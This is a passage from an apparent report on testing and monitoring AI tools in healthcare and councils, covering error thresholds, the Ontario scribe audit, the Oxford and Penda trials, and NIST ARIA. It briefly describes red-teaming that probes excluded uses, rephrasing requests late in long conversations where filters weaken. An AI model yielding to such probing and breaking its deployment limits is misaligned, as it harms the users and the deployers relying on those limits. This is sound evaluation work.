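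The study also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing. This adviser had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested. A hospital with no specialist available for weeks should therefore compare an AI adviser's errors with the harm of waiting.

### Fixing the pass mark

An *acceptance threshold* is a result, set before testing, that a system must reach to be deployed. Setting it beforehand matters because a hospital that has already announced its AI scribe will find it easy to justify a 4% error rate after seeing the results.

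Each level of severity needs its own threshold, because a combined score lets good performance on small matters make up for dangerous mistakes. Wu and colleagues rank systems by a score that weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights to get a stable ranking of models, which is a reasonable aim for a leaderboard but does not justify a hospital treating 24 mild errors as equal to one that might kill a patient.

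A threshold can also be too strict. If 3% of doctors' own notes contain a serious error, a hospital that sets a 1% limit for an AI scribe may reject a product that would have made its records safer. The hospital may still have reasons to be stricter with the scribe, since one software fault can affect every doctor at once.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of consultations. If the test cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A perfect result is therefore possible even when *p* is well above zero. Statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would make a perfect result happen only 5% of the time, and treat higher values as excluded. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

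*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate not excluded | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | no use |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Two perfect notes are almost no evidence of safety, because a scribe that got 77% of its notes seriously wrong would still produce two notes without a serious error about one time in nineteen. In the Tortus experiments, the design that did best on omissions had no major ones in 25 notes, which puts an upper bound of 11% on the share of its notes with major omissions. Asgari and colleagues sort errors into bands of likelihood, where "very low" means fewer than 1% of cases and "medium" starts at 10%. A perfect result on 25 notes therefore can't show that a scribe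 belongs in the "very low" band, and it doesn't quite rule out the bottom of the "medium" band.

At a hospital with 50,000 consultations a year, even a 1% error rate means 500 notes with a serious error. Finding no serious errors in a test of 300 cases is compatible with any rate up to about 1%. The hospital then has to decide whether its doctors could find and correct 500 serious errors scattered through a year's notes. If not, it needs a lower error threshold and a larger test.

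Requiring a perfect result also rejects many good products. A scribe with a true serious error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 cases without a serious error only 22% of the time, and a single error in 300 raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. With 2,000 cases, the hospital could allow up to 12 serious errors and still keep the bound below 1%, and the same scribe would pass about 79% of the time. A larger test is fairer to the supplier and safer for patients, but it requires paying doctors to check 2,000 notes.

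The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that testers drew them at random from the work the system will do. Rewordings of one question are not independent, because a model that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. In the NOHARM tests, the correlation between results on versions of the same case was 0.5 to 0.85, where 1 means that every version gives the same result. A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each case and *r* is the correlation. With eleven versions of each case, the 1,100 items provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. A perfect score on all of them would leave an upper bound on the error rate of roughly 1.6% to 2.6%, compared with 0.3% if the items were treated as independent.

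### Subgroups and excluded uses

A sample that is large enough overall may be far too small for the people most likely to have trouble. If 30 of the 300 consultations involve patients who speak through an interpreter, finding no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of 1% for all patients but 9.5% for those 30. To reach 1% for each of five groups, the hospital would need 300 cases from each. Few hospitals can test that many cases for every group, so they should begin where they have reason to expect errors. Koenecke's study of invented sentences in transcripts is a good reason to begin with stroke patients who have aphasia.

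Testers should also try the uses that the deployer has excluded. They might ask a scribe for a diagnosis through its free-text box, or ask the benefits adviser whether an applicant qualifies. They should repeat each attempt in different words and late in a long conversation, which is when some AI toys' filters became less reliable. They should report these results separately from those for ordinary use. If an excluded use is dangerous, one successful attempt may be enough to send the product back to the supplier.

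The test has to use the product that staff or the public will get. Wu and colleagues ran most of their tests through programming interfaces, then had people type a subset of cases into the ordinary versions of several clinical products. The ordinary versions did worse wherever both results were available, though the two sets of tests took place at slightly different times, so updates may explain part of the gap. Adding instructions to give complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because those tools already had carefully written instructions.

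### Checking an automated grader

Few organisations can pay experts to read thousands of answers, and the testers in Singapore often used a language model as the judge. AI Verify Foundation considers such judges necessary at scale, but advises designing them carefully and calibrating them against human judgements. It adds that cheaper and simpler methods are sometimes available. For example, ordinary software can check whether the income limit in a reply matches the council's table.

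A judge's raw agreement with experts can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error. A judge that approves every note agrees with the experts 95% of the time and finds nothing. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Wu and colleagues compared their automated grader with three doctors on 1,410 decisions about whether a reply had covered a particular action. The grader's average kappa with the doctors was 0.804 and the doctors' average with one another was 0.784, so on this narrow task the grader was about as good a marker as another doctor.

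The researchers also tried grading with models from different companies, because a model may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own. Claude and Gemini graders still rated OpenAI's models highest among the general models, so this bias does not seem to explain that result.

The grader did well largely because doctors had already decided which actions were harmful, so it only had to match a reply against their list. A hospital that asks a model "Is this note safe?" can't rely on that result. Even with a good list, the hospital should have doctors read every note the grader flags and a random sample of those it approves. Without that sample, the hospital cannot estimate how many serious errors the grader misses.

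### Ontario's test of AI scribes

A test can find serious faults yet have little effect on what gets approved. In 2025 Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to health workers. The Ministry of Health had started the programme and partly funded it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the vendors were chosen.

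Vendors first declared that their own products met certain requirements, including the ability to produce comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
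| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, such as pricing and training | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 of 530 points to be approved, with no minimum for any criterion. A government may have good reasons to prefer local suppliers, but this scheme gave 159 points for a presence in Ontario, nearly eight times as many as for accurate notes. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could lose another 139 points and still pass, while one with no presence in Ontario needed a perfect score on everything else.

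The accuracy score was based on two simulated recordings of a health professional with a patient. Every vendor received the same two recordings, ran them through its scribe and submitted the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, judged whether the notes were accurate and complete.

AI scribes from all 20 approved vendors made errors in their notes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned. One such note included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

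These figures count vendors with an error, so they aren't error rates, but they show that a very small test can be informative when it goes badly. A scribe that fails on two independent cases out of two probably has a failure rate above 22%, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound of 78% after two successes. Two recordings were enough to raise serious doubts about several products, but could not have shown that any of them was safe. If Supply Ontario had refused every vendor whose notes named the wrong drug, it could have approved at most eight of the 20.

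Even the few successes are weaker evidence than they appear. The vendors produced their notes offline, with no evaluator watching, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors point out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, though they do not report that any did. With five independent attempts, a scribe that makes a serious error in half its notes would have a 97% chance of producing at least one note without a serious error.

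No one tested whether the AI scribes worked equally well for different speakers. Vendors had to describe how they controlled bias, which was worth up to 10 points, but they did not have to supply test results. The auditors say that accents, for example, might cause a scribe to misinterpret a conversation.

The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to accuracy, bias and security, and setting minimum scores. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave these matters enough weight. It agreed to include minimum thresholds in future purchases of AI systems, but it cited security and privacy as the reason and did not explicitly promise a minimum for accuracy. It also agreed to require the results of bias tests and to consider live demonstrations.

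The minimum accuracy score is the more important of the two reforms. If Supply Ontario had only doubled the points for accuracy, a vendor could still have scored zero on accuracy and passed.

The recommendations on scribes went to Supply Ontario, so the published government reply covers testing more generally. The Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement accepted all five recommendations addressed to it. One concerned a facial recognition system for checking identity, which the vendor had tested on a sample that was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. The ministry promised a more formal review of vendors' testing methods and said that it had already reduced its reliance on vendors' tests. The auditors have not yet verified this and plan to follow up within two years.

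The audit also cited England as a model, because the NHS had told hospitals to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, a status that manufacturers declare for themselves. Less than three months later, British regulators decided that many scribes were not medical devices.

### Whether open-ended output can be certified

Relins and Birks, who want police forces to pause their use of general-purpose AI, would doubt that better scoring could have solved Ontario's problem. They argue that accuracy lacks construct validity as a measure of open-ended text. Whether a summary is fit for use depends on its facts, completeness, framing and relevance to the decision, and the importance of each changes with the task and the reader. Without an agreed definition of success, they argue, nobody can certify that a system achieves it. They also reject the usual answer, expert evaluation, because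 experts need criteria, methods and earlier findings, and policing has none of these for general-purpose AI.

The medical studies suggest that this claim doesn't hold for all open-ended text. The systems in the NOHARM tests wrote free prose, but the graders measured which actions the prose recommended. Doctors largely agreed about those actions, with 95.5% of the ratings for appropriate and inappropriate ones falling within a three-point range on the nine-point scale. A police force could test summaries of witness statements in a similar way. Experienced officers would read each full statement and list the facts that would change what the police do next, such as a threat to a child or a weapon in the house. Testers would then check whether the summary contained those facts.

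The objection is still partly right. The NOHARM researchers kept only cases whose recommendations every reviewing specialist approved, so their doctors had less to disagree about than doctors do in practice. Checking a summary against a list of facts also misses framing. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that describes one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and a summary could do this and still include every listed fact. Testers can catch some of these differences by changing only the names in a statement and comparing the wording of the two summaries, but they have to think of the comparison first, and no test can put an upper bound on a kind of harm that nobody has defined.

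The stakes of a summary may also rise after the test. An officer may ask for one to save time, and a supervisor may later rely on it when deciding whether to act on a risk to a child. Test results for the first use do not cover the second, even though the text is the same.

A good test can support a limited claim, such as that serious errors of the listed kinds occur in no more than 1% of cases like those in the sample, with this version of the product. This does not certify that the product is safe, but it may be enough for an AI benefits adviser that explains published rules to people whose claims a caseworker will assess. It is not yet enough for a police force that has no agreed list of serious errors, where the pause is a reasonable precaution until someone writes a list and tests the product against it.

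Writing the list takes a lot of expert work. NOHARM needed 29 doctors and 12,747 ratings to cover 100 cases, far more than one police force or council could manage for each product it considers. This supports another of Relins and Birks' proposals, an independent national body that would pool expertise and publish its methods. That body could write the test cases once for every force in the country, though it would still have to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changed the model.

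## Testing the tool with its users in the workplace

The benefits adviser could pass every output test the council sets and still leave residents worse off. A resident may omit a fact her claim depends on, or misread a correct answer. Suppose residents supply the necessary facts 80% of the time, the adviser answers those enquiries correctly 95% of the time, and residents act correctly on 80% of the correct answers. Then only about 61% of enquiries end well. A model that always answered correctly would raise this to 64%, while getting residents to supply the facts 95% of the time, with the same model, would raise it to 72%.

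These numbers are invented, but they show why a council needs to test the adviser with people as well as with written questions. The main methods, from the cheapest and least realistic to the most expensive, are:

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | A language model plays the resident | Faults that appear over a long conversation | How real people forget, misread and give up |
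| Controlled user study | Recruited people do set tasks | Whether people reach the right answer with the tool | Real stakes, habits and time pressure |
| Silent running | The tool processes live cases, but nobody sees its output | How it handles real inputs | Whether anyone would act on the output |
| Staged pilot | A small group uses it for real, under supervision | Problems in the workflow, and how much people use it | What would have happened without it, unless there is a comparison group |
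| Randomised trial in normal work | Chance decides who gets the tool | Whether the tool changed the outcome | Rare harms, and the effects of later versions |

Researchers can combine these methods. For example, a controlled user study can assign people to groups at random, and a staged pilot can end in a randomised trial.

### Simulated users

Testers simulate a user by instructing a second language model to play, for example, a tenant who has lost her job and mentions her adult son only if asked. They can run thousands of these conversations overnight and count how often the adviser asks who lives in the household.

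*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks usually present a case that someone has already put into clinical order. In a real consultation, the doctor has to produce that account by interviewing the patient, so a high score on finished cases is no evidence that a model can conduct the interview. The paper calls this the "preformulation gap". Its tests check whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan, and leaves a summary that a clinician could use.

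A simulated patient is still likely to be more articulate than a sick person, and it will read every reply in full. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the University of Oxford's trial of medical chatbots warns that models often do extremely well in conversations with other models but may behave very differently with people. Simulated users are therefore good for finding faults, but finding none is weak evidence that real users will do well.

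### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean and colleagues measured this difference directly in the Oxford trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They recruited 1,298 members of the British public, most without medical training, and gave them medical scenarios written by doctors. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes two of the scenarios, one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out and the other about a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name a likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

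The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. When given the full medical scenarios directly, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that these users chose the right action less than 44% of the time, no better than the control group. A GP writing for Gavi reports that chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming the condition.

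The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from users. One participant asked about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion, although the scenario described gallstones. In other conversations the chatbot mentioned the right condition, but the participant did not notice it or had forgotten it by the end.

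People without medical training can't know which details matter, so it would be unfair to blame the users for all of this. Two participants with the same scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended going to the emergency room. It recommended that the other rest in a dark room and take a painkiller, whereas a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

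The models also had trouble telling an emergency from a problem that could wait, even when given the full scenario. Better conversations with the models would therefore have helped people more in naming the condition than in deciding what to do.

The trial's participants were not ill, and someone in real pain may describe it better or worse than someone reading from a card. The models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-4o used in the trial. An OpenAI spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. This is the right thing to improve, but another trial would have to test whether the extra questions lead people to better decisions.

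### Evidence from newer models

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored the safety of replies in 15,555 real health conversations from four countries in the Global South, and found that safety did not improve as OpenAI upgraded the models. The result is discouraging, but the study did not measure what people did after reading the replies. Users may also have brought harder problems to models they trusted more, which could hide an improvement.

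The same paper cites a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The test involved no real users. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, doctors wrote 60 cases and the researchers varied each one in 16 ways. So the weakness the Oxford models showed with complete scenarios had not disappeared.

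Google has had better results with narrower tasks. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. The study compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an agent that leads people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. Participants who used the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But participants answered the survey right after the conversation, so it is unclear whether their appointments went any better. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

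In a clinic study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. This is a reasonable basis for a larger pilot with a doctor watching, but not for removing the doctor.

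None of these studies repeats the Oxford comparison with current models, so they don't provide an updated figure to replace the 34.5%. The older figure should not be quoted as a fact about today's chatbots.

### Silent running and rollout in Kenya

The Oxford participants used a general chatbot that had not been set up for the task. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, spent more than a year fitting a general model into its clinicians' work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o with instructions that covered Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own protocols. Penda did not fine-tune the model.

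The first version, in 2024, gave good advice that clinicians often didn't use. They had to press a button to ask for it, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe responses, so this version would have passed a test of its outputs alone, but they also found many cases where a clinician had ignored correct advice.

The second version checks the record whenever a clinician finishes an important part of it, such as the diagnosis. It shows green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a serious problem that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. The clinician still makes every decision. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the changes that made this work, and few of them concerned the model:

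- Penda first planned to run the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.
- Early versions raised red alerts for details of a patient's history that these clinics don't normally record, so Penda relaxed the threshold.
- Without a green tick, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.
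- Staff who watched clinicians at work found that the tool had become slow now that many people were using it at once. Engineers got the average response below three seconds.
- Some clinicians wrote up a visit after the patient had already collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to write as they went.

Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the tool ran in what Penda called shadow mode, generating alerts that nobody saw. This let the team compare how often serious problems flagged by the tool remained unresolved when clinicians could see the alerts and when they couldn't.

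In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended in an unresolved red alert. Clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

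The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each visit belonged to. The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | Main period (from 1 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
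| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. In the main period, the tool prevented roughly one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. A four-week pilot could therefore have led Penda to drop a useful tool.

These figures have several limitations. The doctors rated the written record, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The median visit also took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, which is a drawback in a busy clinic.

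Anyone who runs a tool silently should also decide beforehand whether someone will read its most serious warnings in time to act, even though acting on them makes the comparison less clean. In the group without access to the tool's output, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination. Korom and colleagues judge that following the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care.

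### Whether patients got better

In Penda's follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial of the tool, with patients' health as its main outcome. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without AI Consult. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts.

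Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Because the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics, the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After the adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more.

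The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, and its results make a large one unlikely. This is consistent with the first study, since experts again preferred the AI group's records, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. But most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can make little difference to outcomes within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

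Clinicians' behaviour may also explain some of the result. Experts considered about 92% of 1,000 sampled red alerts safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in 57.3%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also started in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some control clinicians may already have learned from AI Consult or from colleagues who had it.

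The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Median consultations lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the first study may not persist.

### AI scribes and the clinician's time

AI scribes are meant to reduce the time clinicians spend writing notes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a relative reduction of 69%.

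Trials in real clinics have found much smaller time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. According to 24x7, the time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and by 18 seconds in the comparison group, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would gain less than eight minutes.

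The gap is partly because the doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla's whole saving came from those visits, it cut the time on each of those notes by around a third. Unlike a simulation, a trial measures how often people choose to use a scribe as well as what it does when they use it, and the hospital is paying for the combined effect.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin found a larger effect among 66 practitioners who had volunteered. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, explain that three randomly chosen groups started using a scribe at different times, so those still waiting served as the comparison. Time on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The reduction in work outside normal hours was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the most extreme values.

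The results on burnout are promising but less certain. In the Wisconsin trial, the share of practitioners with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Everyone had the scribe by the end, so these figures only compare before and after, but the trial's main analysis also found an improvement. Consultant360 reports no significant gain in professional fulfilment, the other main outcome. At UCLA, doctors with either scribe reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but these were secondary results that the researchers want larger trials to confirm.

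Doctors in all of these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who are pleased to get a new tool may report feeling better for a while. The problem is worse without a control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians and found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days, but a quieter month could have caused some of that drop. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled the research, rates the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited, and its range for the effect on burnout in a new setting includes zero.

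Professional medical coders in Wisconsin compared the diagnoses in the notes with those on the final bills. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, and those written without it scored 5.94. Good coding helps a hospital's finance department, but it doesn't show that a note is safe. UCLA's doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" with both scribes.

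### Minutes saved and benefit to patients

Saved time does not necessarily benefit patients. A doctor may use it to listen more carefully, see another patient or go home earlier. A large American study in *JAMA* found modest time savings and about half an extra visit a week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, thinks the time saved is too small to explain the fall in burnout that other studies have found. The UCLA trial's results support her view, since DAX users reported less exhaustion without saving significant time. Perhaps the relief comes from not having to type and listen at once.

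The main outcomes of the UCLA and Wisconsin trials concerned clinicians, though patients may benefit too. Healthwatch, which represents patients in England, cites the Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank, in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The Trust says we have "very little understanding of the outcomes (what those minutes enable)". Healthwatch also collected 44 accounts from the public. One patient, who is also a health professional, found that a summary contained a wrong diagnosis nobody else had noticed. Another praised a letter for being more accurate than earlier ones. People volunteered these accounts, so they can't show which experience is more common.

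Healthwatch also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults. It found that 48% were comfortable with a scribe at a routine check, but only 23% were comfortable with one when discussing domestic abuse. If a patient doesn't mention abuse because a scribe is in use, the note will still be accurate and quicker to write, but the doctor won't learn about the abuse. A hospital that measures only writing time and error rates would count this visit as a success. It should also record how often patients disclose sensitive problems, how long they wait for an appointment, and how often staff have to correct a prescription or a missed referral.

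### NIST's three levels

In 2024, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to bring these kinds of evidence together in one programme. ARIA evaluates an application at three levels. In *model testing*, evaluators check whether the application can do what its developer claims. In *red teaming*, people deliberately try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it as they ordinarily would, and evaluators study what happens.

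For the benefits adviser, model testing would find a wrong income limit, and red teaming might get it to tell someone that she does not qualify. Field testing could show that residents stop reading before they reach the exception that applies to them. The adviser could do well on any two of these tests and fail the third.

ARIA's pilot used three low-risk tasks. One application had to discuss television programmes without revealing the plot, another planned meals, and the third gave travel information. NIST meant the pilot mainly to try out the method, so its results are not evidence that any product is fit for a particular job. These tasks made the pilot easy to run, but people may behave differently when money or health depends on the answer.

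### A staged pilot for the benefits adviser

The council could test its adviser in three stages over about eight months.

During a two-week silent run, the AI adviser drafts answers to residents' enquiries to the council, while caseworkers reply as usual without seeing the drafts. Another caseworker compares the two sets of answers. If the adviser flags an enquiry as an emergency, she reads it the same day.

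During six weeks of supervised use, caseworkers check each draft before it goes to a resident, and the council fixes whatever gets in their way. Results from this stage don't count towards the final decision. The Wisconsin team found a fault during a similar phase before its trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnostic coding from 79% to 35%, until the team redesigned the template and trained its users. During the trial, the effect of that fault would have been hard to separate from the effect of the scribe.

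The randomised trial lasts six months. Residents who agree to take part are randomly assigned to use either the adviser or the existing web pages (the *comparison group*). Both groups can telephone a caseworker at any time. The council recruits for four months and follows each resident for eight weeks.

The *primary outcome* is the share of entitled residents who have claimed the right payment after eight weeks. Counting claims alone would miss residents who wrongly gave up, so a caseworker who does not know which group each resident was in has to interview them and work out what they could have claimed. The council should also record staff time, repeat calls, and results for Polish speakers, but it should not make one of these the main result if the primary outcome is disappointing.

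The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters. If half of entitled residents claim correctly now and the council hopes for 60%, it needs about 390 entitled residents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If 40% of the residents it interviews are entitled, it needs about 1,950 interviews in total, which would take about four months at 500 a month.

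The *stopping rule* has two parts. The council pauses the adviser at once if it misses an emergency or tells anyone that they do not qualify, and restarts it only after finding and fixing the cause. Caseworkers also check 100 randomly chosen conversations a week and pause the adviser if seven or more contain a serious error. If 2% of all conversations contain a serious error, a rate the council has decided it can accept, the weekly check has about a 7% chance of causing a needless pause in four months. If the rate is 8%, the check has about a 91% chance of causing a pause within two weeks.

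The *minimum duration* is the full six months, even if early results look excellent. Early differences between small groups are often due to chance, and a council that keeps checking and stops at the first good result will often be wrong. Early results can also be misleadingly poor, as they were in Penda's first month. The six months should include April, when English councils change their council tax reduction schemes, because an outdated income limit is the first hazard in the council's log.

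## Monitoring a system after launch

If the benefits adviser does well in its trial, the council will offer it to everyone. Within months, the contractor may replace the model, the council may add a payment, and residents may start asking for help with appeals. The council needs a way to notice when the system no longer matches the one it tested.

| What changes | Signal to watch | Event that should trigger a new test |
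|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | Different answers to a fixed set of questions | A new version, or notice that the old one will be retired |
| The deployer adds features or edits instructions | Errors in answers near the change | Any new function, language or group of users, or an agreed number of small edits |
| Inputs shift | New words and topics, or searches that find no document | A change in the rules, or a new topic that reaches an agreed share of questions |
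| Users find new functions | Excluded uses in the logs, or prompts that staff share | The same new use by several people, or one use that could affect a decision about someone |
| Reviewers check less | Shorter reviews and fewer corrections | More errors than the agreed limit in work that staff have already approved |

### Updates to the model and its instructions

In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), NHS England describes testing a model update on Safe Summarisation, a prototype that condenses the notes from a hospital stay. The team replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran both on the same two weeks of synthetic notes. The summaries became more complete and more concise but harder to read, apparently because the newer model packed more information into them. A ward that uses the summaries for quick handovers might prefer the old version.

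The team also expected the newer model to refuse less often when notes mentioned an overdose or self-harm. That would be an improvement, but the summaries could then include sensitive material that nobody had reviewed during testing, so the team recommended extra checks on these notes.

Small edits to the instructions also had measurable effects. The model's summaries became more complete when the team told it to write as a senior consultant, and easier to read when they told it to write as an administrative assistant with no medical training.

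These scores came from a language model that nobody had calibrated against doctors. When the team ran the same notes through the whole process 500 times, the completeness scores varied widely, so the reported gains in completeness are uncertain. The team then used a better method based on 49 questions written with clinicians. A model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary. If only the notes contain the answer, the summary has left something out.

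A buyer may not know that a system has been updated. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial AI scribes this summer and could not get a version identifier for any of them. A hospital in that position could run the same twenty recordings through its scribe every week and treat a sudden change in the notes as a sign of a probable update.

### Inputs that the tests did not cover

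Automated scores can also miss a change in what users type. NHS England's team added an invented disease to the second half of a four-week set of notes and expected the quality scores to fall, but they didn't. The summarising model could infer roughly what the disease was from the symptoms in the notes, and the model scoring the summaries had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other context.

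The council should therefore monitor residents' questions as well as the adviser's scores. If the government introduces a new payment, residents will mention it by name before any score changes. The council can count unfamiliar words and searches that find no suitable document, then write test questions on the topics involved.

Protective measures may also work less well on real inputs. Tortus, the scribe maker, reports in the same collection that its hallucination filter cut the share of passages with invented content from 2.2% to 0.3% in tests on synthetic data, a reduction of about 86%. In real consultations, the share fell from 2.9% to 1.3%, a reduction of about 55%. Tortus was testing its own product, but the gap is a good reason to keep measuring after launch.

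Sometimes the input fails altogether. Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care*, published in January 2026, mentions a case where a consultation recording stopped halfway through and the software made up the rest. Ordinary software could catch many such failures by comparing the length of the recording with the length of the appointment.

### Scope expansion at Veterans Affairs

Tortus describes two ways a scribe's scope can expand. The company may add a function on purpose, or the scribe may begin to influence clinical decisions because the model, its users or its setting have changed. Tortus notes that no established mechanism exists for detecting the second kind of expansion, so it is mostly left to clinicians to notice it when they review the notes.

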